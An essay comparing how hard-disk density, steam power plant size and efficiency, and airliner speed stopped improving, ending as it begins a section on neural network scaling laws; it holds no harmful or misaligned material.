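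Suppose an engineer doubles the density by halving the volume of every grain while keeping the film equally thick. Each grain becomes 29 percent narrower, and the same number of grains fits into half the area, so the signal remains about as clean. But the ratio falls from 60 to 30, and the average grain loses its direction within hours at best.

The engineer can restore the ratio by choosing a material with twice the anisotropy, but if its magnetisation is the same, the head needs about twice the field to write it. Head makers achieved an increase of that size in the 1990s, when they replaced a nickel-iron alloy that saturates at 1.0 tesla with others, ending with a cobalt-iron alloy that saturates at 2.4 tesla. Plumer and colleagues know of no stronger material suitable for a head. A bigger head can also produce a stronger field, but it writes a wider track, as *Numerical optimization of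 writer and media for bit patterned magnetic recording* (2016) points out, so fewer bits fit on the disk.

Engineers call this conflict between a clean signal, thermal stability and the ability to write the "trilemma". The industry had known about thermal flipping for decades, but it became a pressing problem only in the early to mid-2000s. Earlier drives were more stable than they needed to be, so each generation could give up some stability without visibly affecting the trend in density. Falling threshold voltages used up a similar margin in processors.

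### Perpendicular recording, shingles and extra platters

Until 2005, the grains in commercial drives were magnetized along the surface of the disk. In perpendicular recording, they are magnetized up or down. The main advantage is a stronger write field. A soft magnetic layer beneath the recording film acts as part of the head, so the film sits inside the gap, where the field is strongest. Neighbouring bits also help to stabilize each other's magnetization, whereas in the older arrangement they weakened it.

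The idea was decades old by then, and with it density rose from 130 to 520 billion bits per square inch in under four years. Plumer and colleagues think growth would probably have fallen well below 40 percent a year without it. Drive makers also made grains more uniform and write fields sharper. Thermal flipping had first become noticeable at 35 billion bits per square inch. By 2014, according to the roadmap, density had risen twentyfold from that level with no further reduction in grain size.

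Shingled recording overlaps tracks so that they can be narrower than the head that writes them. The head writes a track, moves over by less than its own width, and writes the next one partly on top, like roof shingles. The strip left uncovered is still wide enough for the sensor to read. But changing one track damages its neighbour, so the drive has to rewrite a series of tracks to change a little data. According to heise online's *Seagate Mozaic 4+*, shingling raises the capacity of Seagate's newest platters by 10 percent, from 4 terabytes to 4.4.

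Makers also added platters. Helium causes less turbulence and friction than air, so a sealed drive filled with helium can hold more platters in the same case. In October 2024, Western Digital (2024) announced drives with 11 platters. Adding platters increases capacity without increasing density, and each one adds material and two more surfaces to read and write. Going from 11 platters to 14, as the company plans, would add 27 percent to capacity at the same density, but the fixed height of the case limits how many platters can fit.

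A more radical proposal, bit-patterned recording, replaces random grains with manufactured islands that each hold one bit. Each island is large enough to be stable in a material that is easy to write. But the head would have to reverse its field about once a nanosecond, exactly in time with the islands passing below, and small variations in rotation speed or island position would make it miss some islands. *Bit Patterned Magnetic Recording* (2015) also estimates that heat would limit density to 2 or 3 trillion bits per square inch without some extra help in writing. Seagate and Western Digital have removed the technology from their roadmaps.

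### Heat-assisted recording

Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) allows the disk's film to have a much higher anisotropy than the head could write cold. A laser in the head heats a tiny spot of the disk to more than 400°C, near the temperature at which the material stops being magnetic, so that a modest field can set the direction of the grains' magnetization. Once the spot cools, the magnetization becomes very hard to reverse, so the data can be stored for years.

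Drives using this method were difficult to manufacture. The heated spot has to be less than 50 nanometres wide, far smaller than a lens can focus laser light, so the light passes through a metal structure that concentrates it just above the disk. The cycle of heating, writing and cooling takes less than a nanosecond. It must not disturb neighbouring tracks, and the head and disk have to withstand it repeatedly.

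Early projections had HAMR drives reaching the market as soon as 2009, but Seagate didn't begin selling them commercially until early 2024. In March 2026, Trantham reported more than 15 months of volume shipments. Meanwhile, the older technology went further than expected. Plumer and colleagues had described HAMR as a technology for densities beyond a trillion bits per square inch, but Fontana and colleagues list a drive with 1.1 trillion in 2016, years before HAMR was on sale.

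Seagate (2026) announced in March that it was shipping HAMR drives of up to 44 terabytes in volume to two large cloud companies. Each drive has ten platters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Seagate begins shipping 44TB hard drives with HAMR tech to data centers*, so each platter holds up to 4.4 terabytes. The densest disk of 2025 stored about 2.13 trillion bits per square inch, by Lauhoff and Shahidi's figures. If that disk was Seagate's previous model, which held 3.6 terabytes per platter, the new one stores about 2.6 trillion bits per square inch.

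Western Digital nearly matched this capacity without HAMR. In February, Western Digital (2026) announced a 40-terabyte drive that combines shingling with an improved form of perpendicular recording. The drive was shipping by August, according to StorageReview's *WD bets 8x bandwidth beats more terabytes as 40TB UltraSMR starts shipping*. Western Digital expects to produce its own HAMR drives in volume in 2027.

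So far HAMR has not brought back the old rate of growth. Seagate plans to begin customer testing of a drive of at least 50 terabytes in 2027, according to *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027* (Shilov, 2026). *希捷HAMR产能已卖到2028年* (2026), from the Chinese news site 华商网, reports that the first shipments are due in 2028. Going from 44 terabytes to 50 in about two years would mean growing roughly 7 percent a year.

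Western Digital has a more ambitious target of 100 terabytes by 2029. Reaching it would require capacity to grow 36 percent a year from 2026, partly through the extra platters. There is reason to doubt this target, because the industry has lowered earlier ones. In 2018 it expected 100-terabyte drives around 2025, but a year later it expected only 50 terabytes by 2026.

HAMR also leaves two problems with small grains. First, Trantham notes that very small grains lose some of their anisotropy, so *K* falls along with *V*. Second, a hot grain can settle in the wrong direction before it cools, because the field's effect on a grain weakens as the grain gets smaller, while the thermal energy stays the same. *Thermally induced error* (2011) argues that this failure to write reliably, rather than the later loss of data, sets the ultimate limit on magnetic recording.

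### What moved to flash and what stayed on disk

Even when density was growing fastest, the increase did little to shorten the wait for a particular piece of data. At 7,200 revolutions a minute, a platter takes 8.3 milliseconds to turn once, so the average wait for the right spot to come around is about 4.2 milliseconds, and the head also has to move to the right track. Seagate's *The Path to AI at Scale*, the data sheet for a 36-terabyte drive, lists 170 random reads a second. Reading the whole drive at its top speed of 270 megabytes a second would take 37 hours.

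Flash memory has no moving parts, so it avoids this delay. It also survives knocks and fits into a phone. In a 2005 article, Walter had imagined tiny hard drives everywhere, but flash took that market, and makers stopped producing the smallest drives around 2010. Flash later took over most laptops and the parts of data centres where speed matters most.

Disks are still used for bulk storage because they are cheaper than flash. Lauhoff and Shahidi's averages for 2025 are about $15 per terabyte for disk and $66 to $70 for flash. Western Digital says flash costs six to ten times as much per terabyte, but the company now sells only disks and has a reason to give a high figure.

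Flash costs more per bit than disk, even though its best chips store almost nine times as many bits per square inch. The IBM figures for price and density imply very roughly $4 for a square inch of disk surface and more than $150 for a square inch of flash chip. Coating a platter is much simpler than making a chip with many layers of memory cells.

Makers still ship more disk capacity than flash. In 2025 they shipped about 1,645 exabytes (billion gigabytes) of disk storage and about 1,000 of flash, including the flash in phones. The research firm IDC estimates that disks hold 89 percent of the data at leading cloud companies, according to a Seagate press release reprinted by TechPowerUp. At the average prices, however, flash brought in two to three times as much revenue as disks.

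Disk prices fell more slowly once density growth slowed. If a square inch of disk costs the same to make each year, annual density growth of 40 percent lowers the cost per bit by 29 percent a year, while growth of 8.5 percent lowers it by only 8 percent. The actual price per terabyte fell about 13 percent a year from 2012 to 2025. Some of the extra decline probably came from putting more platters in each drive, which spread the cost of the motor, case and electronics. Prices in 2012 were also unusually high because floods in Thailand had damaged factories in 2011.

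The price of flash fell somewhat faster, by 17 percent a year. If both rates continued, flash would need about 30 more years to match the price of disks. *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) notes that disks remain in use despite long-standing predictions that they would disappear.

Demand from AI data centres has since pushed disk prices up. Western Digital's average price per terabyte rose 28 percent in a year, according to 鲍's *西部数据电话会*, a Chinese report on the company's October 2026 earnings call. The company told investors that it would meet demand by raising density rather than building more drives.

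## The size and efficiency of steam power plants

Builders of steam power plants improved them mostly by making them larger, whereas chipmakers and disk makers improved their products mostly by making things smaller. Like the developers of neural networks, the builders expected larger machines to be better, and for most of a century they were right. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) calculate in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* that the inflation-adjusted cost of generating electricity from coal in the United States fell 90 percent between 1902 and 1970.

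A steam plant burns fuel in a boiler to turn water into high-pressure steam. The steam expands through a turbine, which drives a generator, and a condenser then cools the steam back to water. A boiler with its turbine and generator is called a unit, and a plant may have several.

### Why larger units cost less per megawatt

A boiler that is twice as wide, deep and tall has eight times the volume but only four times the wall area. Engineers approximate this with the "six-tenths rule", under which cost grows as capacity to the power 0.6 (Gordon, 1992, *Forward into the Past*). Doubling a unit's capacity then raises its cost by 52 percent, so each megawatt costs 24 percent less. The amount of material needed roughly fits the rule. Borum (1989), in *The Size-Reliability Tradeoff and the Construction Cost of Coal-Burning Generating Units*, notes that a 600-megawatt unit needs only twice as much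 steel and piping as a 200-megawatt one, which implies an exponent of 0.63.

Larger plants also spread other costs over more output. Komiya's 1962 study, which Borum reviews, implies that a plant with units twice as large needed only about 40 to 50 percent more staff. Units on the same site can share coal handling, waste disposal and transport links.

Building larger units saved less on construction than the six-tenths rule suggests. *The effects of technological change, experience and environmental regulation* (Joskow and Rose, 1984) analysed more than 400 coal units built between 1960 and 1980. By its simplest estimate, doubling a unit's size lowered the cost per megawatt by about 12 percent. McNerney and colleagues calculate that, if the same relation held earlier, growth in unit size would have cut the cost per megawatt by about 41 percent between 1908 and 1970. The cost actually fell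 by about 80 percent.

Cheaper construction accounts for only 12 percent of the fall in the cost of electricity between 1902 and 1970. Better efficiency accounts for 55 percent, and running plants for more of the year accounts for 26 percent. But size also contributed to efficiency, because fuel-saving equipment was expensive and was easier to justify on a large unit.

### Why hotter steam saves fuel

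The Carnot formula gives the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

maximum efficiency = 1 − *T*cold ÷ *T*hot

Both temperatures are in kelvin. With steam at 538°C (811 kelvin) and a condenser at 30°C (303 kelvin), the limit is 1 − 303/811, or about 63 percent.

Each further increase in steam temperature raises the efficiency limit by less. With the same condenser, going from 200°C to 350°C raises the limit by 15 percentage points, from 350°C to 500°C by 9, and from 500°C to 650°C by 6.

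A steam plant can't reach the Carnot limit, partly because the water absorbs much of its heat while warming up or boiling, well below the top temperature. Raising the pressure helps because water then boils at a higher temperature. Above about 3,200 pounds per square inch (psi), or 220 times atmospheric pressure, water turns into steam without boiling, and engineers call plants that operate above this pressure supercritical. Engineers also gained efficiency by sending partly expanded steam back to the boiler for reheating.

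A typical American design uses steam at 538°C and 2,400 psi with one reheat. McNerney and colleagues put the thermodynamic limit on its efficiency at about 46 percent. Heat escaping from the boiler, imperfect turbines, friction and the plant's own pumps reduce the efficiency to about 70 percent of that limit, or about 32 percent, which is close to the average for American coal plants.

### The American record

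In 1903 a Chicago utility installed a 5-megawatt turbine, then among the largest in the world. A Seattle plant of the same decade had turbines of 3 and 8 megawatts, according to Towns and Nature (2022). In *Turbines vs. Engines in Units of Small Capacities* (1915), the engineer Barstow described a general trend towards "a few units of large size". The largest unit reached 208 megawatts in 1929, and then the Depression and the Second World War held back growth until the 1950s. Borum gives figures for new coal units built after that.

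| Years | Average size (megawatts) | Largest (megawatts) | Supercritical share of new capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1954 | 124 | 175 | 0% |
| 1955–1959 | 168 | 335 | 1% |
| 1960–1964 | 242 | 704 | 12% |
| 1965–1969 | 407 | 950 | 42% |
| 1970–1974 | 591 | 1,300 | 62% |
| 1975–1980 | 545 | 1,300 | 31% |
| 1981–1982 | 517 | 891 | 6% |

The capacity of the largest new unit thus grew about 10 percent a year for two decades, doubling roughly every seven years. No American coal unit built since has been much larger than 1,300 megawatts.

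Efficiency stopped rising well before size did. The first plants, in the 1880s, turned less than 3 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity. The average reached 22 percent in 1947 and about 33 percent by the end of the 1950s, and it has stayed at 32 to 34 percent since.

Growth in unit size might have stopped simply because demand for electricity slowed, but Gordon argues that until about 1970 the available technology had determined the size of units more than demand had. New plants built from 1947 to 1950 had an average of two units each, and utilities would have bought a single larger unit instead if one had been available at a lower cost per megawatt.

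### Corrosion, creep and Eddystone 1

Hot steel under constant load slowly stretches, a process called creep, and eventually cracks. Affordable boiler steels creep too quickly much above 565°C. Steels with more chromium and nickel withstand more heat, but they cost more. Those available around 1960 also expanded more and conducted heat poorly, so thick parts tended to crack as they warmed and cooled.

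Corrosion also accelerated. Gordon, drawing on the historian Richard Hirsh, reports that typical steam temperatures rose by 100°F (56°C) from the 1950s to the 1960s and that corrosive activity increased fiftyfold. Adding 56°C to steam at 538°C raises the Carnot limit by about 2.4 percentage points. That would save at most about 4 percent of the fuel, and a few extra weeks of repairs could easily cost more than the fuel saved.

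Two plants tested how far utilities could raise steam pressure and temperature. Philo 6, in Ohio, was the first commercial supercritical unit and used steam at 4,500 psi and 621°C, according to ASME's *Philo 6 Steam-Electric Generating Unit*. Eddystone 1, near Philadelphia, followed in February 1960. Its designers chose 5,000 psi and 649°C, but problems with the metal led the operators to run it at about 4,700 psi and 610°C for most of its life. By the Carnot formula, the lower temperature reduced the maximum possible efficiency by only about 1.4 percentage points. Eddystone 1 remained one of the country's most efficient steam plants, but later American plants mostly used cooler steam.

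The limit was therefore more economic than physical. The best plants of the 1960s reached 40 percent efficiency, and a plant at 40 percent burns 17.5 percent less fuel than one at 33 percent. If fuel is half the cost of electricity, that cuts the cost by about 9 percent, and higher construction and repair costs can cancel out the saving. McNerney and colleagues note that average efficiency kept rising in Europe and Japan after it had stalled in the United States. Better steels later made higher temperatures more practical, and China has built many 1,000-megawatt coal units that use steam at around 600°C.

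### Economies of scale after counting outages

When efficiency stopped improving, American utilities relied more on size to cut costs, but large units broke down more often. They had more parts that could fail, they took longer to cool down for repairs and heat up again, and their parts were under enormous force. Gordon gives the example of a 7-pound turbine blade subjected to 33 tons of centrifugal force.

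The usual measure of reliability is equivalent availability, the share of its maximum output that a unit could produce over a year, given its outages and periods of reduced power. For American fossil-fuel units in the 1970s, Borum reports an average of 83 percent at 100 to 199 megawatts and 68 percent at 800 megawatts or more. Gordon cites a larger difference, with units above 600 megawatts out of service up to five times as much as units of around 100. That is probably an extreme case, since Borum's averages imply that the largest units lost a little under twice as much output as the smaller ones.

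Combining these averages with Joskow and Rose's construction cost estimate shows how much of the saving was left. Costs are relative to those of a 200-megawatt unit.

| Unit size (megawatts) | Construction cost per megawatt | Availability | Construction cost per unit of available output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.00 | 80% | 1.00 |
| 400 | 0.88 | 72% | 0.98 |
| 800 | 0.78 | 68% | 0.91 |

A unit four times as large costs 22 percent less per megawatt, but only 9 percent less per unit of electricity it can produce. Even the 9 percent figure overstates the savings, because a utility needs spare capacity in case a unit fails, and losing 800 megawatts at once is harder to cover than losing 200.

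Joskow and Rose found that utilities could get the full savings in construction cost only with supercritical units, which became cheaper to build than ordinary ones above about 600 megawatts. But the large supercritical units were especially unreliable. Joskow and Rose concluded that utilities had probably abandoned the technology because it performed poorly and expected demand for electricity had fallen, rather than because of its construction cost.

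Borum reviews several other studies that tried to find the cheapest size. Perl (1982) found that electricity from ordinary units cost about the same at any size above 200 megawatts, while supercritical units kept getting cheaper as they got larger. Houldsworth (1985) put the cheapest size at 150 to 250 megawatts. Borum also analysed 84 units and generally favoured sizes of 300 to 400 megawatts, with an availability of 85 to 90 percent.

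Borum's exact figure calls for some caution because the fitted equation gives costs that are hard to believe. A 1,300-megawatt supercritical unit would cost $84 per kilowatt with 60 percent availability and $24,200 per kilowatt with 95 percent. Schmalensee and Joskow (1986) had found no significant link between reliability and construction cost in 71 units. The studies agree more closely that scale saved less than construction costs suggested, at least for ordinary units.

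Some of the reliability problems were temporary. After their first year of service, Westinghouse units shipped in 1965–1969 had a forced-outage rate of 9 percent, compared with 0.5 percent for those shipped in 1980–1984. Power Magazine later found that large coal units had lower non-fuel operating costs than those under 500 megawatts. Large units might have become a good investment if utilities had waited for manufacturers to fix the early designs.

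### Why utilities kept ordering larger units

Until the Second World War, manufacturers usually ran a new design for some time and fixed its faults before building a larger one. Gordon, following Hirsh, calls this "design by experience". After the war, demand grew so fast that they switched to "design by extrapolation", planning the next size before they had operating results from the last. One participant at a 1955 engineering conference warned that "size has now outrun progress".

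Utilities encouraged the faster approach. Engineers made up 67 percent of their management in 1964, and some companies competed to have the most advanced plants. In a 1989 book, Hirsh argues that the industry's long success with one technology left it poorly prepared for that technology to stop improving. Most managers did not recognise how serious the technical problems were, or did not want to, and concentrated on financial and public relations problems. Average efficiency had levelled off by about 1960, yet the average new unit more than doubled in size between the early 1960s and the early 1970s.

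*Fifteen Years Later* (Hirsh, 2013) calls the end of improvement "technological stasis". Because of this stasis, utilities had no way to offset higher costs when fuel prices jumped in 1973, so they raised electricity prices, and customers used less. Consumption fell in 1974 and again in 1982, and from 1973 to 2012 it grew only about 2 percent a year.

Slower growth made large units harder to use. A utility with 5,000 megawatts of capacity and 6 percent annual growth, roughly the sector's earlier rate, needs 300 more megawatts a year, so it takes less than three years to need all of a new 800-megawatt unit. At 2 percent growth, that takes about eight years, and the utility has to pay for the unused capacity in the meantime.

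Pollution rules also raised costs. Joskow and Rose estimated that sulphur scrubbers added about 15 percent to a unit's construction cost and cooling towers about 6 percent. But the rules can't explain the original problems, because serious faults appeared in equipment from the early 1960s and utilities began responding to the rules only after 1970. The rules, inflation, longer construction times and smaller units all help explain why construction costs per megawatt doubled between 1970 and 1987.

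### Combined-cycle gas turbines

The replacement came from the gas turbine, a machine related to the jet engine. It compresses air, burns gas in it and expands the hot mixture through a turbine. In a combined-cycle plant, the exhaust then heats water to drive a steam turbine, as Scientific American explains. If the gas turbine converts 40 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity and the steam turbine converts 35 percent of the remaining 60 percent, the plant's efficiency is 61 percent (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.35).

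Gas enters a modern gas turbine at around 1,500°C or more, far hotter than any steam boiler could withstand. The turbine can survive this because the hottest gas touches relatively few parts, and engineers can coat the blades with ceramic and cool them with air from inside. A steam plant has to hold hot steam at very high pressure in long tubes and thick pipes, which would be much more expensive to make from the same materials.

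Combined-cycle plants also weakened the case for very large units. In the 1990s a typical gas turbine produced 150 to 250 megawatts, and a utility could add one at a time as demand grew. A 1978 law had already opened the market to independent producers, and according to Hirsh, they could often generate electricity at costs comparable to the utilities'. That undermined the main argument for giving large utilities a monopoly.

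Gas turbines have since become larger too, and the biggest now exceed 500 megawatts. The efficiency of the best combined-cycle plants has risen from just over 60 percent in 2011 to about 64 percent. The American coal figures use a different convention, which also counts the heat in the exhaust's water vapour as fuel energy. By that convention, the best combined-cycle plants are about 58 percent efficient, compared with 33 percent for an average coal plant. Manufacturers are still raising temperatures with new metals and ceramics. According to ASME's *The New Dawn of Turbomachinery*, a 1 percent gain in the efficiency of installed gas turbines would save more than $1 billion a year in fuel.

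## The speed of airliners

Today's airliners are no faster than those of 1960. By then, jet engines had taken airliners almost to the speed of sound. Concorde later flew more than twice as fast, but only two airlines bought it.

### Cruising speeds and the airspeed record

| Year | New airliner | Cruising speed (mph) | Airspeed record that year (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1926 | Ford Trimotor | 100 | 278 |
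| 1936 | Douglas DC-3 | 190 | 441 |
| 1953 | Douglas DC-7 | 350 | 755 |
| 1958 | Boeing 707 | 550 | 1,404 |
| 1970 | Boeing 747 | 560 | 2,070 |
| 2011 | Boeing 787 | 560 | 2,193 |

The cruising speeds are approximate, and the records exclude rocket planes. From 1926 to 1958, cruising speed rose about 5.5 percent a year. If that rate had continued, airliners would now cruise at about 20,000 mph, faster than a satellite in low orbit.

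Large airliners have cruised at about Mach 0.8 to 0.85 since the first Boeing 707s. The Mach number is an aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound in the air around it. Sound travels more slowly in cold air. Test-flight figures in *NASA’s X-59 QueSST Goes Supersonic* (D'Urso, 2026) imply that the speed of sound is about 650 mph at 43,400 feet.

Military aircraft kept getting faster for almost two decades longer than airliners did. The SR-71, an American reconnaissance aircraft, set the current speed record for a jet in July 1976, at more than Mach 3. So airliner speeds levelled off below the highest speed that engineers could reach.

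### Why drag rises near the speed of sound

Air speeds up as it passes over a wing, so some of it reaches the speed of sound while the aircraft is still at about Mach 0.8. The patch of supersonic air ends in a shock wave, an abrupt jump in pressure that turns kinetic energy into heat and disturbs the flow behind it. The resulting wave drag rises steeply as the aircraft goes faster. Sweeping the wings back delays this drag to higher speeds, which allowed the first jet airliners to fly as fast as they did. A very slender aircraft can fly faster than sound, but it still has to overcome wave drag for the whole flight.

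Engineers measure the effect with the ratio of lift to drag. Lift equals weight in level flight, so an aircraft with a ratio of 17 needs thrust equal to one seventeenth of its weight. An early Boeing 747 had a ratio of about 17, and Concorde had a ratio of about 7 at Mach 2. Dietrich Küchemann, an aerodynamicist who helped develop Concorde's wing, gave a rule of thumb for the best practical ratio at supersonic speeds. It is 4 × (*M* + 3) ÷ *M*, where *M* is the Mach number, which gives 10 at Mach 2 and 8 at Mach 3. By this rule, a better design could have had a higher ratio than Concorde, but one still far below the 747's.

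The Breguet range equation shows what this does to range:

range = *H* × *η* × (*L*/*D*) × ln(*W*₀/*W*₁)

*H*, about 2,700 miles, is the height to which a kilogram of fuel could lift its own weight if none of its energy were wasted. *η* is the share of the fuel's energy that the engines turn into useful work, *L*/*D* is the ratio of lift to drag, and *W*₀ and *W*₁ are the aircraft's weights before and after it burns the fuel.

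| | Concorde | Early Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|
| Engine efficiency, *η* | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Lift-to-drag ratio | 7 | 17 |
| The two multiplied | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| Range on fuel weighing 43% of the aircraft | 4,400 miles | 8,300 miles |
| Takeoff weight per seat | 1.85 tonnes | 0.9 tonnes |
| Fuel per seat-mile (747 = 1) | 3.9 | 1 |

Concorde's engines were more efficient than the 747's, because at Mach 2 the air reaches the engines already compressed. That made up for only part of the extra drag. Concorde needed almost twice as much fuel per tonne for each mile, and it weighed about twice as much per seat, partly because fuel made up so much of its takeoff weight. The equation ignores the climb and the acceleration through Mach 1, so it underestimates the fuel both aircraft used, especially Concorde. On the other hand, Concorde's passengers would otherwise have flown first class, where each seat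 takes up much more of a 747 than the average seat does.

A faster aircraft can make more trips in a day, which spreads its purchase price over more passengers. This helped the first jets replace propeller aircraft, which were slower and smaller. Concorde had only about 100 seats, compared with more than 360 in a 747, so even at Mach 2 it provided about a third fewer seat-miles per hour.

### Heat, engine noise and the sonic boom

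Air heats up as it comes to rest against an aircraft's nose, and the temperature rise grows with the square of the Mach number. When the outside air is at −56°C, the nose reaches about −25°C at Mach 0.85, 117°C at Mach 2 and over 330°C at Mach 3. A passenger on Concorde's last flight noticed that the windows felt warm, according to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026). Aluminium weakens if it spends thousands of hours much above 130°C, so Concorde's designers stayed near Mach 2. Much faster aircraft needed titanium or steel, which cost more and were harder to work.

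Most noise near airports comes from jet engines throwing air backwards to produce thrust. The thrust depends on the mass of air moved per second multiplied by the speed the engine adds to it, while the energy depends on the mass multiplied by the square of that speed. Moving twice as much air and adding half the speed therefore gives the same thrust for half the energy, with much less noise. Later subsonic engines do this with a large fan at the front, but such a fan adds too much drag at Mach 2, so Concorde had narrow engines with a very fast, loud exhaust. It also burned extra fuel in that exhaust for takeoff.

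Above Mach 1, shock waves come off an aircraft's nose, tail and every major part in between, as a NASA engineer explained to FlightGlobal. On the way down they merge into two sudden pressure changes, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. The boom follows the aircraft along its whole route, so everyone within miles of the flight path hears it.

In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested how people would react to sonic booms. Over six months, military jets made more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City, and about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not live with them. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), public backlash against such tests led to the agency's 1973 ban on civil flights above Mach 1 over the United States. Researchers had been unable to find a level of boom that people would accept, so the agency limited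 speed instead. Concorde could still fly over land below Mach 1, but its high fuel use then brought passengers almost no benefit.

### The cancelled Boeing 2707, and Concorde

The American government paid for most of the development of a larger and faster aircraft, the Boeing 2707, which was designed to carry more than 250 people at Mach 2.7. Forecasters in the 1960s expected supersonic airliners to sell in the hundreds. Congress ended the funding in March 1971, before Boeing had completed a prototype. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise and possible damage to the upper atmosphere.

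Britain and France continued with Concorde, but in January 1973 Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy it. The ban didn't take effect until that April, but airlines could see that it was likely, so it may have influenced them. The price of oil jumped in October, too late to explain their decision.

Air France and British Airways flew 14 Concordes between them, carrying their first passengers in January 1976. The Soviet Union's Tu-144 also carried passengers, but for only about seven months. Some people would pay very high fares to fly Concorde between London or Paris and New York, and British Airways made an operating profit on it in some years, after the governments had absorbed the development costs. But the market was too small to justify building more. A crash near Paris in 2000 killed 113 people, and demand was weak after the attacks of September 2001. With maintenance costs also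 rising, both airlines retired their Concordes in 2003.

### How much of the journey a faster flight saves

Suppose a traveller from New York to London spends five hours getting to the airport, checking in, waiting, collecting bags and reaching a hotel. A faster aircraft shortens the flight but not those five hours.

| Aircraft | Flight | Door to door | Saving from the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
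| Propeller airliner | 14 hours | 19 hours | – |
| Subsonic jet | 7 hours | 12 hours | 37% |
| Concorde | 3.5 hours | 8.5 hours | 29% |
| Twice as fast again | 1.75 hours | 6.75 hours | 21% |

Amdahl's law applies here too, with time at the airport corresponding to the sequential part of a program. On a two-hour flight, doubling the speed saves one hour of a seven-hour journey. Each doubling of speed also saves half as many hours as the one before. A traveller who values an hour at $100 would pay up to $700 extra to change from a propeller aircraft to a jet, but only $350 to change from a jet to Concorde.

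### From speed to fuel, safety and range

In 2001 Boeing offered airlines the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown at up to Mach 0.98, a smaller increase in speed but one without a sonic boom. Airlines preferred lower running costs, and at the end of 2002 Boeing dropped it for the aircraft that became the 787, which flies at Mach 0.85 and uses about 20 percent less fuel than the aircraft it replaced. This is probably the clearest evidence of what airlines wanted, because the same manufacturer offered them both the faster aircraft and the more efficient one.

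Airliners kept improving in other ways after 1960. New airliners of the mid-2010s burned roughly 45 percent less fuel per passenger-mile than those of the late 1960s because they had better wings, lighter materials, more seats and engines with large fans. The average American air fare, adjusted for inflation, has fallen by roughly 40 to 50 percent since the late 1970s, though some of that drop came from competition after deregulation.

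Safety improved even more. Worldwide, about one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, and about one for every 14 million in 2018–2022. Safety thus improved 40-fold in five decades, or about 7 percent a year, which is faster than cruising speed ever rose.

Range also increased, because engines became more efficient and drag fell, both of which extend range in the Breguet equation. The first 707s often had to stop for fuel when they crossed the Atlantic against the wind. Airlines now fly nonstop from Singapore to New York, about 9,500 miles. On a long journey, avoiding a two-hour stop saves as much time as flying considerably faster.

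### The overland ban and new supersonic aircraft since 2025

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the overland ban by 3 December, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The FAA missed the deadline and proposed a replacement in the summer of 2026. Until it adopts a final rule, civil aircraft still need special permission to exceed Mach 1 over the United States. The House of Representatives passed a bill in March 2026 that would require the change, and a Senate committee approved a similar one in July.

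The proposed rule limits noise instead of speed. An aircraft could fly at any speed as long as its boom raised the pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, about a twentieth of the increase Concorde caused. One way to comply is a technique called Mach cutoff. Air is warmer near the ground, so sound travels faster there, and a shock wave travelling down bends back upwards. In still air, the boom doesn't reach the ground if the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at ground level. The FAA's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026) gives that speed as about 770 mph, or roughly Mach 1.2 at cruising height. The Colorado company Boom Supersonic demonstrated the technique in February 2025 with its small test aircraft, the XB-1.

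Mach cutoff would allow a much smaller gain than Concorde offered. Over the 2,450 miles between New York and Los Angeles, cruising at 770 mph instead of 560 would cut a little over an hour from a door-to-door journey of more than nine hours.

NASA is trying to make higher speeds over land acceptable with the X-59, an experimental aircraft shaped to keep its shock waves from merging into a loud boom. Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’* (2026) reports that it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet on 12 June 2026. That flight could not show how quiet the aircraft is, because an F-15 flying alongside made its own boom, according to GeekRadar's *NASA now owns the X-59* (2026). NASA took ownership of the X-59 in November and plans to fly it over communities and ask residents what they heard. Even if residents hardly notice the sound, the FAA's proposal would forbid any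 boom above 0.11 pounds per square foot. An international standard for quieter booms is not due until 2031.

Boom Supersonic's planned airliner, the Overture, would fly at Mach 1.7. In 2021 the company expected to finish the first one in 2025, fly it in 2026 and carry passengers by 2029 (Fortune, 2021). By November 2026 it had just run the core of the engine for the first time (Kardoudi, *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*, 2026). United Airlines has ordered 15, though one of its executives told The Air Current that calling it a firm order would be inaccurate. In October United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said of the 2029 target, "It's going to take longer" (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026).

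Aerion, a rival of Boom that was developing a supersonic business jet, closed in 2021 because it could not raise enough money. Air France's chief executive and others think supersonic travel is too expensive to become widespread, according to Skift's *New York to London in 3 Hours?*. Boom's founder, Blake Scholl, replies that Concorde was a prestige project that never had to make commercial sense, whereas airlines are helping to develop the Overture. For now, Boom is selling a gas turbine based on the Overture's engine core to power AI data centres, with $1.2 billion in orders, and Scholl told an audience that the profits would pay for the airliner, according to Aerospace America.

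## Neural networks: scaling parameters and data

Airliners stopped getting faster when each further increase in speed cost more and saved less time. Enlarging neural networks has brought diminishing returns from the start, but developers kept doing it because the returns were predictable.

A developer can give a network more parameters or train it on more data. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so

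training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Doubling either input doubles the compute. On a fixed budget, a larger network has to train on less data.

### The advice of 2020

The first widely used scaling laws for language models came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in each input, as long as the others were not in short supply.

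| Input | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Fall in loss from ten times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Data | 0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Compute, divided in the best way | 0.050 | 3% | 11% |

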